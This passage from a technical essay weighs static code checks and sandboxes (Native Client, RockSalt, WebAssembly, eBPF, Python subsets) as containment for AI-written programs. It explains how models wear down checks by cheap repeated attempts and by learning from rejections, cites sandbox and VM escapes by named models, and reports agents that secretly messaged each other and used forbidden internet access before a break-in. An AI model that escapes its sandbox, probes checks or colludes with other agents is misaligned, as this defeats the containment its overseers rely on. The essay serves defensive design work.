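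Attempts have also become cheap. In 2008, the main expense was a researcher's time, whereas many of the runs in that study cost about a dollar each, and some lasted for more than a hundred messages. Each tenfold increase in the computing power given to a model raised the success rate by roughly the same amount. Trying to get one short script past a syntax check should cost less than attempting a container escape.

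Learning from rejections is less new. ADsafe's checker was public, so attackers could run it repeatedly on their own computers and adjust the program after each error. A model can do the same in seconds. smolagents makes this easier by listing the allowed packages when it rejects an import. An honest model needs that list to correct its program, and the developers can't show it only to honest models.

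Chen and Lin relied on this ability. When a command their model proposed failed in the sandbox, they returned the result to the model so that it could repair the command. Models can also keep working for a long time. *VMs won't contain cyber-capable agents* (Dinaburg, 2026) describes a test for the security company Trail of Bits in which OpenAI's GPT 5.6-Cyber worked for about twelve hours with very little human help, abandoning approaches that failed and returning to earlier ones.

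### How small chances add up

Suppose that a check wrongly passes one hostile program in 10,000, and that attempts are independent. The chance that a single attempt fails is 0.9999. The chance that *n* attempts all fail is 0.9999ⁿ, so the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.9999ⁿ.

| Attempts | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1% |
| 100 | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 9.5% |
| 10,000 | 63% |
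| 50,000 | 99.3% |

The rate of one in 10,000 is only an illustration, because a real rate can't be calculated from advisories. But the table shows why a check can look excellent to a tester who tries a hundred hostile programs and still be nearly worthless against a model that tries 50,000. At a dollar each, 10,000 attempts would cost $10,000, which is expensive for a prank but not for an attack on a company's stored passwords.

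Real attempts are not independent. A check normally gives the same answer every time it sees the same program, so resubmitting a program gains nothing. A model's programs also tend to resemble one another, and all of them may miss the same gap. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the check has no gap this model could ever find, and a 50% chance that it passes two of the model's hostile programs in 10,000. The average rate is still one in 10,000. But after 50,000 attempts, the chance of success is about 50%, instead of the 99% it would be if attempts were independent, because in half of the cases no number of attempts would be enough.

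Learning from rejections, by contrast, raises the attacker's chance of success. If exactly one of 10,000 possible programs gets through, an attacker who picks at random, repeats included, has the 63% chance in the table after 10,000 tries. An attacker who never repeats a rejected program is certain to succeed within 10,000 tries. If each rejection revealed enough to rule out half of the remaining programs, about 14 tries would be enough. No real check reveals that much on every attempt, but an error message that names the offending construct reveals much more than a bare refusal.

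Agents may also learn from one another. In the OpenAI incident, agents that were supposed to work separately found a way to leave each other messages, and used it to share their discoveries. Their separate runs became one long attempt, concentrated on the hardest problems. About 93% of the exercises they discussed came from a group of 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved.

A sound check never passes a program that breaks its rule, no matter how many attempts the attacker makes or how much they learn. The number of attempts matters only if an assumption behind the soundness proof is false. However, a guest program could still misuse a permitted tool without breaking the rule.

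An operator whose check isn't sound can still limit the number of attempts. Ten refusals in a row might be a good reason to stop an agent and have someone review its work. That helps only if the reviewer understands what is happening. In late May, an OpenAI team noticed some of the agents' messages and forbidden internet access, but the people who handled a related security incident on July 5 didn't learn of their significance. The break-in at Hugging Face followed within days.

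### Containers and virtual machines under attack

An operator who distrusts syntax checks would normally run the code in a container or a virtual machine, as Hugging Face recommends. Models have made progress against both of these too. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, solved every task in Marchand and colleagues' container benchmark at least once. In Dinaburg's test that August, GPT 5.6-Cyber escaped from a virtual machine three times, even after Dinaburg had updated the software.

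Both tests favored the attacker. The researchers deliberately put known weaknesses in the containers, and nobody monitored the containers. Dinaburg used a personal development machine rather than a hardened server, and started the agent outside the virtual machine but with access to the inside. In both tests, the model had been told to escape.

The attempts were also conspicuous. All 14 of Mythos Preview's failures in the extended tests left the sandbox unresponsive, and Dinaburg's main job was to restart the computer when it froze. Marchand and colleagues count such crashes as failures because in real use a crash would attract attention and stop the agent. A script that fails a syntax check is less noticeable, since it usually leaves only an error message, which agents produce routinely.

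The results of the two tests suggest that an operator can no longer treat a container or virtual machine as sufficient protection. Marchand and colleagues cite advice from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre to use a virtual machine as the bare minimum, with a container inside it to remove unneeded permissions. The results don't show that a virtual machine is no better than a syntax check, because neither test compared the two. Rashidi also found no study that had tested an isolation system and an access-control system against the same attacks.

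### Defenders with the same models

Defenders can use these models too, and they have some advantages over attackers. They have the source code, they can run as many trial attacks as they like, and one good repair can block a whole class of attacks. If a model can find the gaps in a check for a few thousand dollars, the check's developers could pay for that search before releasing it.

Some evidence suggests that this works, at least for finding flaws. Dinaburg's test, part of Trail of Bits' Patch the Planet project, uncovered previously unknown flaws, including one in the virtual-machine software QEMU that now has a bug report. Chen and Lin's tool is as useful to a project checking its own blocklist as it is to an attacker. They told Anthropic about the gap in Claude Code's list.

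Fixes can take time to reach users. Dinaburg's second escape relied on flaws that the developers of a networking library had already repaired. The repairs had not reached the version of Linux on the test machine, and one had never been labeled as a security fix. A model that reads the public record of changes can find such a repair before most users have installed it. Lists of forbidden commands are also hard to extend, because adding a couple of hundred commands would stop agents from doing much of their ordinary work. Stinner gave up on pysandbox partly because its restrictions had a similar effect.

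Access to capable models is also uneven. Willison argues that the Hugging Face incident is the strongest case yet that "the imbalance of model availability" is making software harder to secure. Dinaburg had preview access to a specialized security model, which the maintainer of a small sandboxing library may not get. OpenAI expects that many other models, including open-source ones, will soon be as capable as those in the July incident. That would help attackers as much as maintainers.

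Even a defender with equal access has to do more work than the attacker. Suppose a developer tries 50,000 hostile programs against a check and none gets through. At 95% confidence, the check could still let through up to about six such programs in 100,000. At that rate, an attacker who also made 50,000 independent attempts would have about a 95% chance of success. To reduce that chance to about 6%, the developer would need some 2.5 million trials in which no program got through. Even then, the estimate would hold only if the attacker's programs resembled the ones the developer tried.

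## Would a much smaller language do better?

Proving that a check is sound is much easier for a small language than for JavaScript, and a developer who has such a proof doesn't need millions of trial attacks. The web companies of 2008 couldn't choose a small language because people had to write in their safe subsets and existing applications had to keep working, so the subsets stayed close to JavaScript and kept many of its peculiarities. An operator who runs model-written code usually has no old programs to support and can tell the model to write in whatever language is easiest to check.

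Maffeis and Taly suggested that Js, their subset without `this` or computed property names, could suit sites where developers write applications from scratch. Some of these restrictions would also have left most existing gadgets, or small applications, unaffected. By the usage figures they cited, banning `eval` and computed property names would have affected at most 6.9% of the gadgets written for Windows Live and 21.1% of those written for Google, and developers could have rewritten some of the affected gadgets.

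A ban that broke a fifth of existing gadgets was a serious problem for a web company. If a model writes each program anew, the same ban requires only an extra instruction and an occasional second attempt. But JavaScript without `eval` and computed access still has implicit conversion and shared prototypes. A stronger argument for restriction is that the host can start with a language whose rules make programs easy to check. Engineers have tried this for compiled programs in browsers and for extensions to the Linux kernel, with very different results.

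### Native Client's rules for machine code

Google's Native Client let a web page run compiled programs at nearly full speed. These programs were machine code for x86 processors, the kind in most personal computers. x86 is a large language, but Google made the code checkable by accepting only programs that followed a few extra rules (Yee, Sehr and colleagues, 2009, *Native Client*).

The main difficulty was that x86 instructions vary in length. If a program jumps into the middle of an instruction, the processor reads the remaining bytes as a different instruction, one that a checker reading from the beginning would never have seen. Programs also compute some of the addresses they jump to, so the checker faces the same problem as with `o[key]` in JavaScript. Native Client dealt with it as follows:

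- Read from the first byte, the program must be an unbroken series of permitted instructions.
- No instruction may cross a 32-byte boundary.
- A jump to a fixed address must land on the start of an instruction.
- A jump to a computed address must directly follow an instruction that rounds the address down to a multiple of 32.

If the guest computes the address 1000, for example, the rounding changes it to 992. An instruction always starts at 992 because no instruction may cross that boundary. The checker doesn't need to predict the address, since every possible rounded address is safe. It also treats the rounding and the jump as a single unit, so the guest can't enter between them and skip the rounding.

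Yee and colleagues proved that a guest could therefore run only instructions that the checker had examined. The proof has three cases, because a program can reach its next instruction only by continuing in sequence, jumping to a fixed address or jumping to a computed one. The checker could then reject every instruction that called the operating system directly. The processor's memory limits kept the guest's reads and writes inside its assigned region, and the checker rejected any instruction that could change those limits.

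The rules also banned the ordinary instruction for returning from a function, which reads its destination from memory, because another part of the guest could have changed that destination between the check and the return. ADsafe's style filter had a similar gap between checking a value and using it.

The checker had fewer than 600 statements of C and could process about 30 megabytes of code per second. Google didn't have to trust the compiler, because the checker examined its output. Programmers barely noticed the rules, since a modified compiler followed them automatically. Moving an 11,000-line video decoder to Native Client required adding about twenty lines. The rules slowed a standard set of test programs by less than 5% on average, though one program's file grew by more than half.

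Even this checker had serious flaws at first. Google's engineers found critical defects by testing it with randomly altered programs. They also found that certain unusual instruction prefixes could hang some processors until the power was switched off and on, so they allowed only prefixes with a known use. Google's contest for outsiders exposed more exploitable bugs. Yee and colleagues considered the checker robust after these repairs, but they still put a second sandbox around it to filter requests to the operating system.

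### A checker with a proof

In *RockSalt* (2012), Morrisett, Tan and colleagues presented an alternative checker for Native Client and proved its core correct. They thought Google's checker was hard to reason about because it mixed identifying each instruction with deciding whether to allow it.

RockSalt compares the program with three patterns: permitted instructions that don't jump, jumps to fixed addresses, and a rounding instruction followed by a jump. It rejects anything that matches none of them, so the patterns work as an allowlist. The patterns become tables that a very short program can follow, and the largest table has only 61 states. On a generated program of about 200,000 lines, RockSalt took 0.24 seconds and Google's checker took 0.90.

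The researchers wrote a formal description of the processor in Coq, a program that checks mathematical proofs. They then proved that an accepted program, started in a safe state, always returns to a safe state after one instruction, or after two when the guest rounds an address and then jumps to it. In a safe state, the guest's code and memory limits are unchanged and the next instruction is one the checker approved.

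The proof took about 10,000 lines, although the Coq version of the checker has only about 80. Writing it also revealed a mistake that testing had missed. The researchers had checked their description against a real processor on more than 10 million instructions from compiled programs. When they tried to prove that no sequence of bytes could represent two different instructions, they found they had copied one bit incorrectly for a rarely used form of a common instruction.

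The guarantee had limits. RockSalt didn't support floating-point arithmetic, which many programs need, and its description of the processor left out programs that do several things at once. The researchers translated the final checker into C by hand and tested the translation, but did not prove it correct. A later tool, uwplse's *SaltShaker*, found seven bugs in RockSalt's description of the processor by comparing it with another x86 specification, and the developers then fixed them. Such a bug doesn't necessarily let a hostile program through, but the proof can't rule that out because it covers only the processor as described.

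### WebAssembly and the compiler after the check

In May 2017, Google announced that it would phase out Native Client in most of Chrome in favor of WebAssembly, which worked in more browsers. WebAssembly's designers avoided the awkward features of machine code. A jump can only go to the edge of an enclosing block of code, never to a computed address. Before a program runs, a validator confirms that every instruction receives values of the right type and that every function the program names exists.

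A compiler must still translate a validated program into machine code and make sure that the program can't read or write outside its own memory, usually by adding run-time checks. Johnson, Thien and colleagues warn in *Доверя́й, но проверя́й* (Russian for "trust, but verify") that compilers may optimize the program after adding these checks, and that a mistake in the optimization can undo them. A bug of this kind in the Lucet compiler would have let a hostile program escape its sandbox and read any memory.

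The validator could not catch that bug because the compiler introduced it after validation. Native Client avoided this weakness by checking the final machine code. Any sandbox built on WebAssembly depends on its compiler being correct, including Figma's, which uses the QuickJS interpreter.

### The Linux kernel's checker

Linux lets users add small programs to its kernel, the core of the operating system, to monitor activity or process network traffic. These programs use a format called eBPF, and a static checker called the verifier examines each one before it runs. The verifier must establish that the program always finishes and never uses memory it shouldn't. If the verifier wrongly accepts a program, that program can take control of the whole machine.

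The verifier has a harder job than Native Client's checker, because it has to estimate the values a program will compute. *Keel* (Cai, Chang and Nagarakatte, 2026) gives the example of a program that writes two records, one after the other, into 800 bytes. If the first record takes *n* bytes, the second starts at position *n* and may take up to 800 − *n* bytes, so it can never go past the end. But the verifier keeps a separate range for each value. It records that the second record's start and length are each between 0 and 800, concludes that the record might end at 1,600, and rejects the program.

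The verifier has also accepted dangerous programs, which is worse than rejecting harmless ones. *eBPF Security in the Wild* (Chen, Ming and colleagues, 2026) collected 2,766 flaws in eBPF and its official tools from 2016 to 2025, 520 of them in the verifier. Most entries come from the kernel's record of repairs and only 197 from public vulnerability databases, so many of the flaws have probably never been shown to be exploitable.

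One flaw from 2022 shows how adding a feature can break the check. Some kernel functions return a memory address, or zero if they fail. A program has to test for zero before it does arithmetic on the result. The verifier enforced this rule with a blocklist of address types, so it allowed early arithmetic on any type not listed. Linux 5.8 had introduced a type that wasn't on the list. The verifier could then record a value as zero when the running program had a different value, and an attacker could use the difference to read and write kernel memory. RockSalt would have rejected an unfamiliar case like this.

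Even when the verifier works as designed, it misses some harmful programs. *Heimdall* (2026) identifies nine classes of bug in programs that the verifier accepts, including some that leak kernel memory to ordinary applications. In one case, the verifier could confirm that a program had enough room for the text it was copying, but couldn't determine where the text was supposed to end.

### Programs that bring their own proof

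Proof-carrying code requires the guest's author to supply a proof that the program is safe. The host only has to check the proof, which is much easier than finding one. It doesn't matter who wrote the proof or why, so a host could accept one from a model it doesn't trust at all.

Researchers have added a limited form of this to eBPF. When the verifier can't show that an operation is safe, it writes down the conditions under which the program reaches that operation, *P*, and the safety requirement, *C*. In the example with two records, these are:

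- *P*: 0 ≤ *n* ≤ 800
- *C*: *n* + (800 − *n*) ≤ 800

A program outside the kernel then tries to prove that "*P* and not *C*" is impossible. Here it succeeds because *n* + (800 − *n*) always equals 800. The full proof has 33 steps, most of them about how the computer stores the numbers. The kernel checks each step and lets the verifier continue if they are all valid. This method has allowed Linux to accept thousands of safe programs that the verifier had rejected.

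Security now depends on the proof checker. Cai and colleagues studied one with about 5,000 lines of C and found 13 bugs. Some of its arithmetic rules were wrong, and for some kinds of proof step it accepted the stated conclusion without checking it. The researchers showed that an attacker could forge a proof and get an unsafe program past the verifier.

Their replacement, Keel, has a computer-checked proof that it accepts only valid proofs, never misuses memory and always finishes within a limited time. In their tests, it accepted every valid proof that the old checker had accepted, plus 16 more, and rejected the forgeries. It was also 1.3 times as fast. The guarantee still assumes that the verifier produces the right condition and that the C compiler is correct.

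### Small languages for models

Model-written programs are often short, and most only need to call a few functions and combine the results. Several developers have therefore tried giving models a smaller language.

The simplest approach is to remove parts of Python. *STELP* (2026) lets an operator choose a "safe grammar" for each use, perhaps one without outside packages, and checks the model's program against it before running the program. *DrugClaw and DrugAudit* (2026) describes an agent that answers questions about medicines and writes its programs in a fixed subset of Python. The subset has no `while` loops, classes or `lambda` functions, and allows only approved built-in functions. A time limit stops programs that still run too long. If the check rejects a program, the agent runs an ordinary search instead.

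The check rejected fewer than 1% of the medicine agent's programs. This supports the argument that strict rules hinder a model little, at least for a narrow task. But the rejection rate doesn't show whether a hostile program could escape. The agent still uses Python with some syntax and built-in functions removed, and pysandbox took a similar approach and failed.

Monty is a new Python interpreter, written in Rust, that supports only part of the language. It contains none of the standard interpreter's code, so it avoids the large body of C that made pysandbox so hard to secure. Guest code can reach files or the network only through functions and folders that the host provides. Monty starts in microseconds, but its developers call it experimental and "not ready for prime time". It normally runs inside the host's own process, where a bug in the interpreter could expose the host. *Running Pydantic’s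 Monty Rust sandboxed Python subset in WebAssembly* (Willison, 2026) describes putting it inside WebAssembly to add a second boundary.

*LACUNA* (2026) uses types instead of a reduced syntax. A developer leaves a gap in a program, describes in ordinary words what should fill it, and states the type of result it must produce. The model writes the missing code while the program is running. Before the new code runs, the compiler checks that it produces the right type and uses only names available at the gap. If the surrounding program provides a function for reading a calendar but none for sending email, code that calls an email function by name won't pass the check.

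The smallest of these languages belongs to *SPA* (2026), a system for agents that handle private data. The model writes a plan rather than a general program, using a few kinds of step such as reading, extracting, branching, repeating, acting and reporting. Tool arguments can't contain calculations, and branching conditions can't contain arbitrary code. The developers chose a standard data format so that software can restrict the output to well-formed plans as the model writes.

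The plans are simple enough for the checker to follow data through them. Each step has labels that show how confidential its data is and how far the agent should trust that data. The checker can reject a plan that would send a confidential document to an outsider, even if the agent has permission both to read documents and to send messages. A syntax check on ordinary Python would find only two permitted function calls. A monitor that watches only one run can't enforce a general ban on leaks, whereas the checker can examine every branch of the plan.

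### How much strictness costs a model

A model can easily follow a rule such as "don't use `while`", but it has more trouble showing a checker that a value always stays within a certain range. *Characterizing and Bridging the Diagnostic Gap in eBPF Verifier Rejections* (2026) tested a model on 75 eBPF programs that the verifier had rejected. The model repaired 22 of them, with one attempt at each.

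Part of the problem was the error message, which shows where the verifier stopped, often far from the line that caused the error. When a new tool pointed the model to that line, the model repaired 38 programs. The programs in this test had already failed, so the result can't be compared directly with the medicine agent's rejection rate. It suggests that a small language isn't necessarily easy to write in, and that an operator should count failed attempts when evaluating one.

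Detailed error messages can also help an attacker find gaps in a checker. If the checker is sound, the host can safely tell the model exactly what went wrong.

### The functions outside the language

A language that can only do arithmetic is easy to make safe, but it isn't much use to an agent. The host has to add functions that read files, search a database or send messages, and making the language smaller doesn't limit what those functions can do.

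Native Client gave guest code no direct access to the network or the user's files. In its designers' example, a photo editor saves pictures through a separate storage service, which has to treat the editor as hostile. The service might restrict the editor to a single folder and limit how much space it uses. The designers also listed the communication channels between guest and host among the places an attacker might try to break in.

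Chen and colleagues attributed 1,851 of the 2,766 flaws, about two thirds, to the part of eBPF that runs approved programs and connects them to the rest of the kernel. They examined 642 of the 2,766 more closely and found that 58 were mistakes in the functions that eBPF programs can call, and 100 were flaws elsewhere in the kernel that eBPF exposed. A perfect verifier would not have fixed either group.

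A guest can also misuse functions that work correctly, for example by refunding the wrong customer. No language can exclude that call without excluding correct refunds too. *SPA* can stop confidential data from reaching the wrong place because someone has labeled the data and written a rule for it. To block the wrong refund, it would need a different rule, and probably information about the order.

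### Pressure to add features

A small language also tends to grow, because some programs that people want to run will not fit and the easiest response is to allow more. The dangerous address type in eBPF came with a new feature. Developers then complained that the verifier rejected too many safe programs, and researchers responded with the 5,000-line proof checker, which had 13 bugs. Both additions made eBPF more useful but also gave attackers something new to target.

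Languages built for models will probably face the same pressure. An operator whose agent fails a task because *STELP* forbids a package can allow the package. Monty's users already know the rest of Python and will notice what is missing. A language that looks like Python is easier for a model to write, but it gives people more reasons to ask for the features it leaves out.

A language can grow without weakening the check. RockSalt's checker is designed so that developers can add an instruction by extending a pattern, generating new tables and repeating the proof. Keel's designers also expected growth, and decided in advance that each new rule of arithmetic would need its own proof. Keel keeps these rules in a list, and adding one requires no change to the checker. The 2022 flaw in eBPF arose because Linux's developers could add a new type of address without deciding how the verifier should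 treat it.

### When a check before running has held

Native Client's checker is the best example of a check that worked, although its early versions had serious flaws. It enforced a narrow rule about which instructions a guest program could run, without having to predict the values the program would compute. The processor controlled memory access, which would have been much harder to check from the code. The checker rejected any program that contained something it didn't recognize.

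The check also applied to the machine code that would run, so no compiler could undo it afterward. The rules were simple enough that RockSalt enforced them with a short checker, proved the checker's core correct, and tested its description of the processor against real hardware. WebAssembly is also a simple language, but it relies on a compiler after validation. The eBPF verifier checks a small language too, but it has to track the values a program could compute, and it has grown along with the kernel.

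An operator designing a language for a model can meet most of these conditions. The language could leave out computed names, hidden conversions and shared objects, and a new interpreter could run exactly the syntax tree that the checker approved. The host's functions would still need separate work. Each must be safe with any argument a guest can pass, in any order of calls, and there must be few enough for someone to check them all.
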